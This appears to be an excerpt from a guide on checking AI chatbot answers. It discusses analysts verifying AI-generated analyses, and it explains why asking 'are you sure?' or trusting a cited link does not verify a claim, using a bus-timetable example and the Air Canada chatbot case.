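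Reading the procedure first is reasonable because it can reveal a step in the wrong order that a plausible total would hide, but it also misled two of the analysts. One of them, working on the November returns, looked through the original data, then used the AI's explanation and code to work out what the result should be. The analyst accepted the AI's result because it matched this expected answer, but the two matched because both relied on the same misreading of the question. It would have been safer to write down an expected answer from the question and the data before reading the explanation.

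The study describes behaviour and doesn't test which order catches more errors. Participants had also just completed a practice task containing a mistake, so they were probably more alert than they would be at work, and they couldn't ask the assistant follow-up questions. O'Brien and colleagues cite the study as an example of people successfully checking data by eye, but they also cite another that found checking this way could make people overconfident in wrong results. A glance can reveal an error, as with the 2,800 flights, but a table that looks normal may still be wrong.

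### False checks

Asking the chatbot "are you sure?" is easy but doesn't verify the answer, because the question gives the model no new information about the bus. The chatbot may repeat 23:40, or apologise and offer 23:10, and the traveller can't tell from either reply whether the first answer was right. Asking which page the time came from and then opening that page is more useful.

A link doesn't show that an answer is right, because the linked page may be unrelated to the claim or contradict it. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer the opposite of the airline's bereavement fare policy while linking to that policy. The reader has to find the sentence or table cell that supports the claim, and then check its date. If the claim gives a time, such as 23:40, searching a long page for it takes a few seconds, and if the time isn't there, the page doesn't support the claim. If it is there, the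 reader still has to check the heading above it, which may limit the time to "Monday to Friday".

A false check is harder to recognise when the same claim appears on another website. Suppose the traveller searches for the last 17 bus on 4 July and finds a travel blog that also gives 23:40. If the blogger got that time from a chatbot, both sources may share one mistake, and their agreement is no better evidence than agreement between two chatbots. The writing style won't reliably show who or what wrote the page, so a better test is to ask how the blogger could have known the time. Someone who waited at the stop last Independence Day could have known the time for that year. Someone who copied the holiday timetable may have linked to it, and the traveller can then use the timetable instead of the blog.
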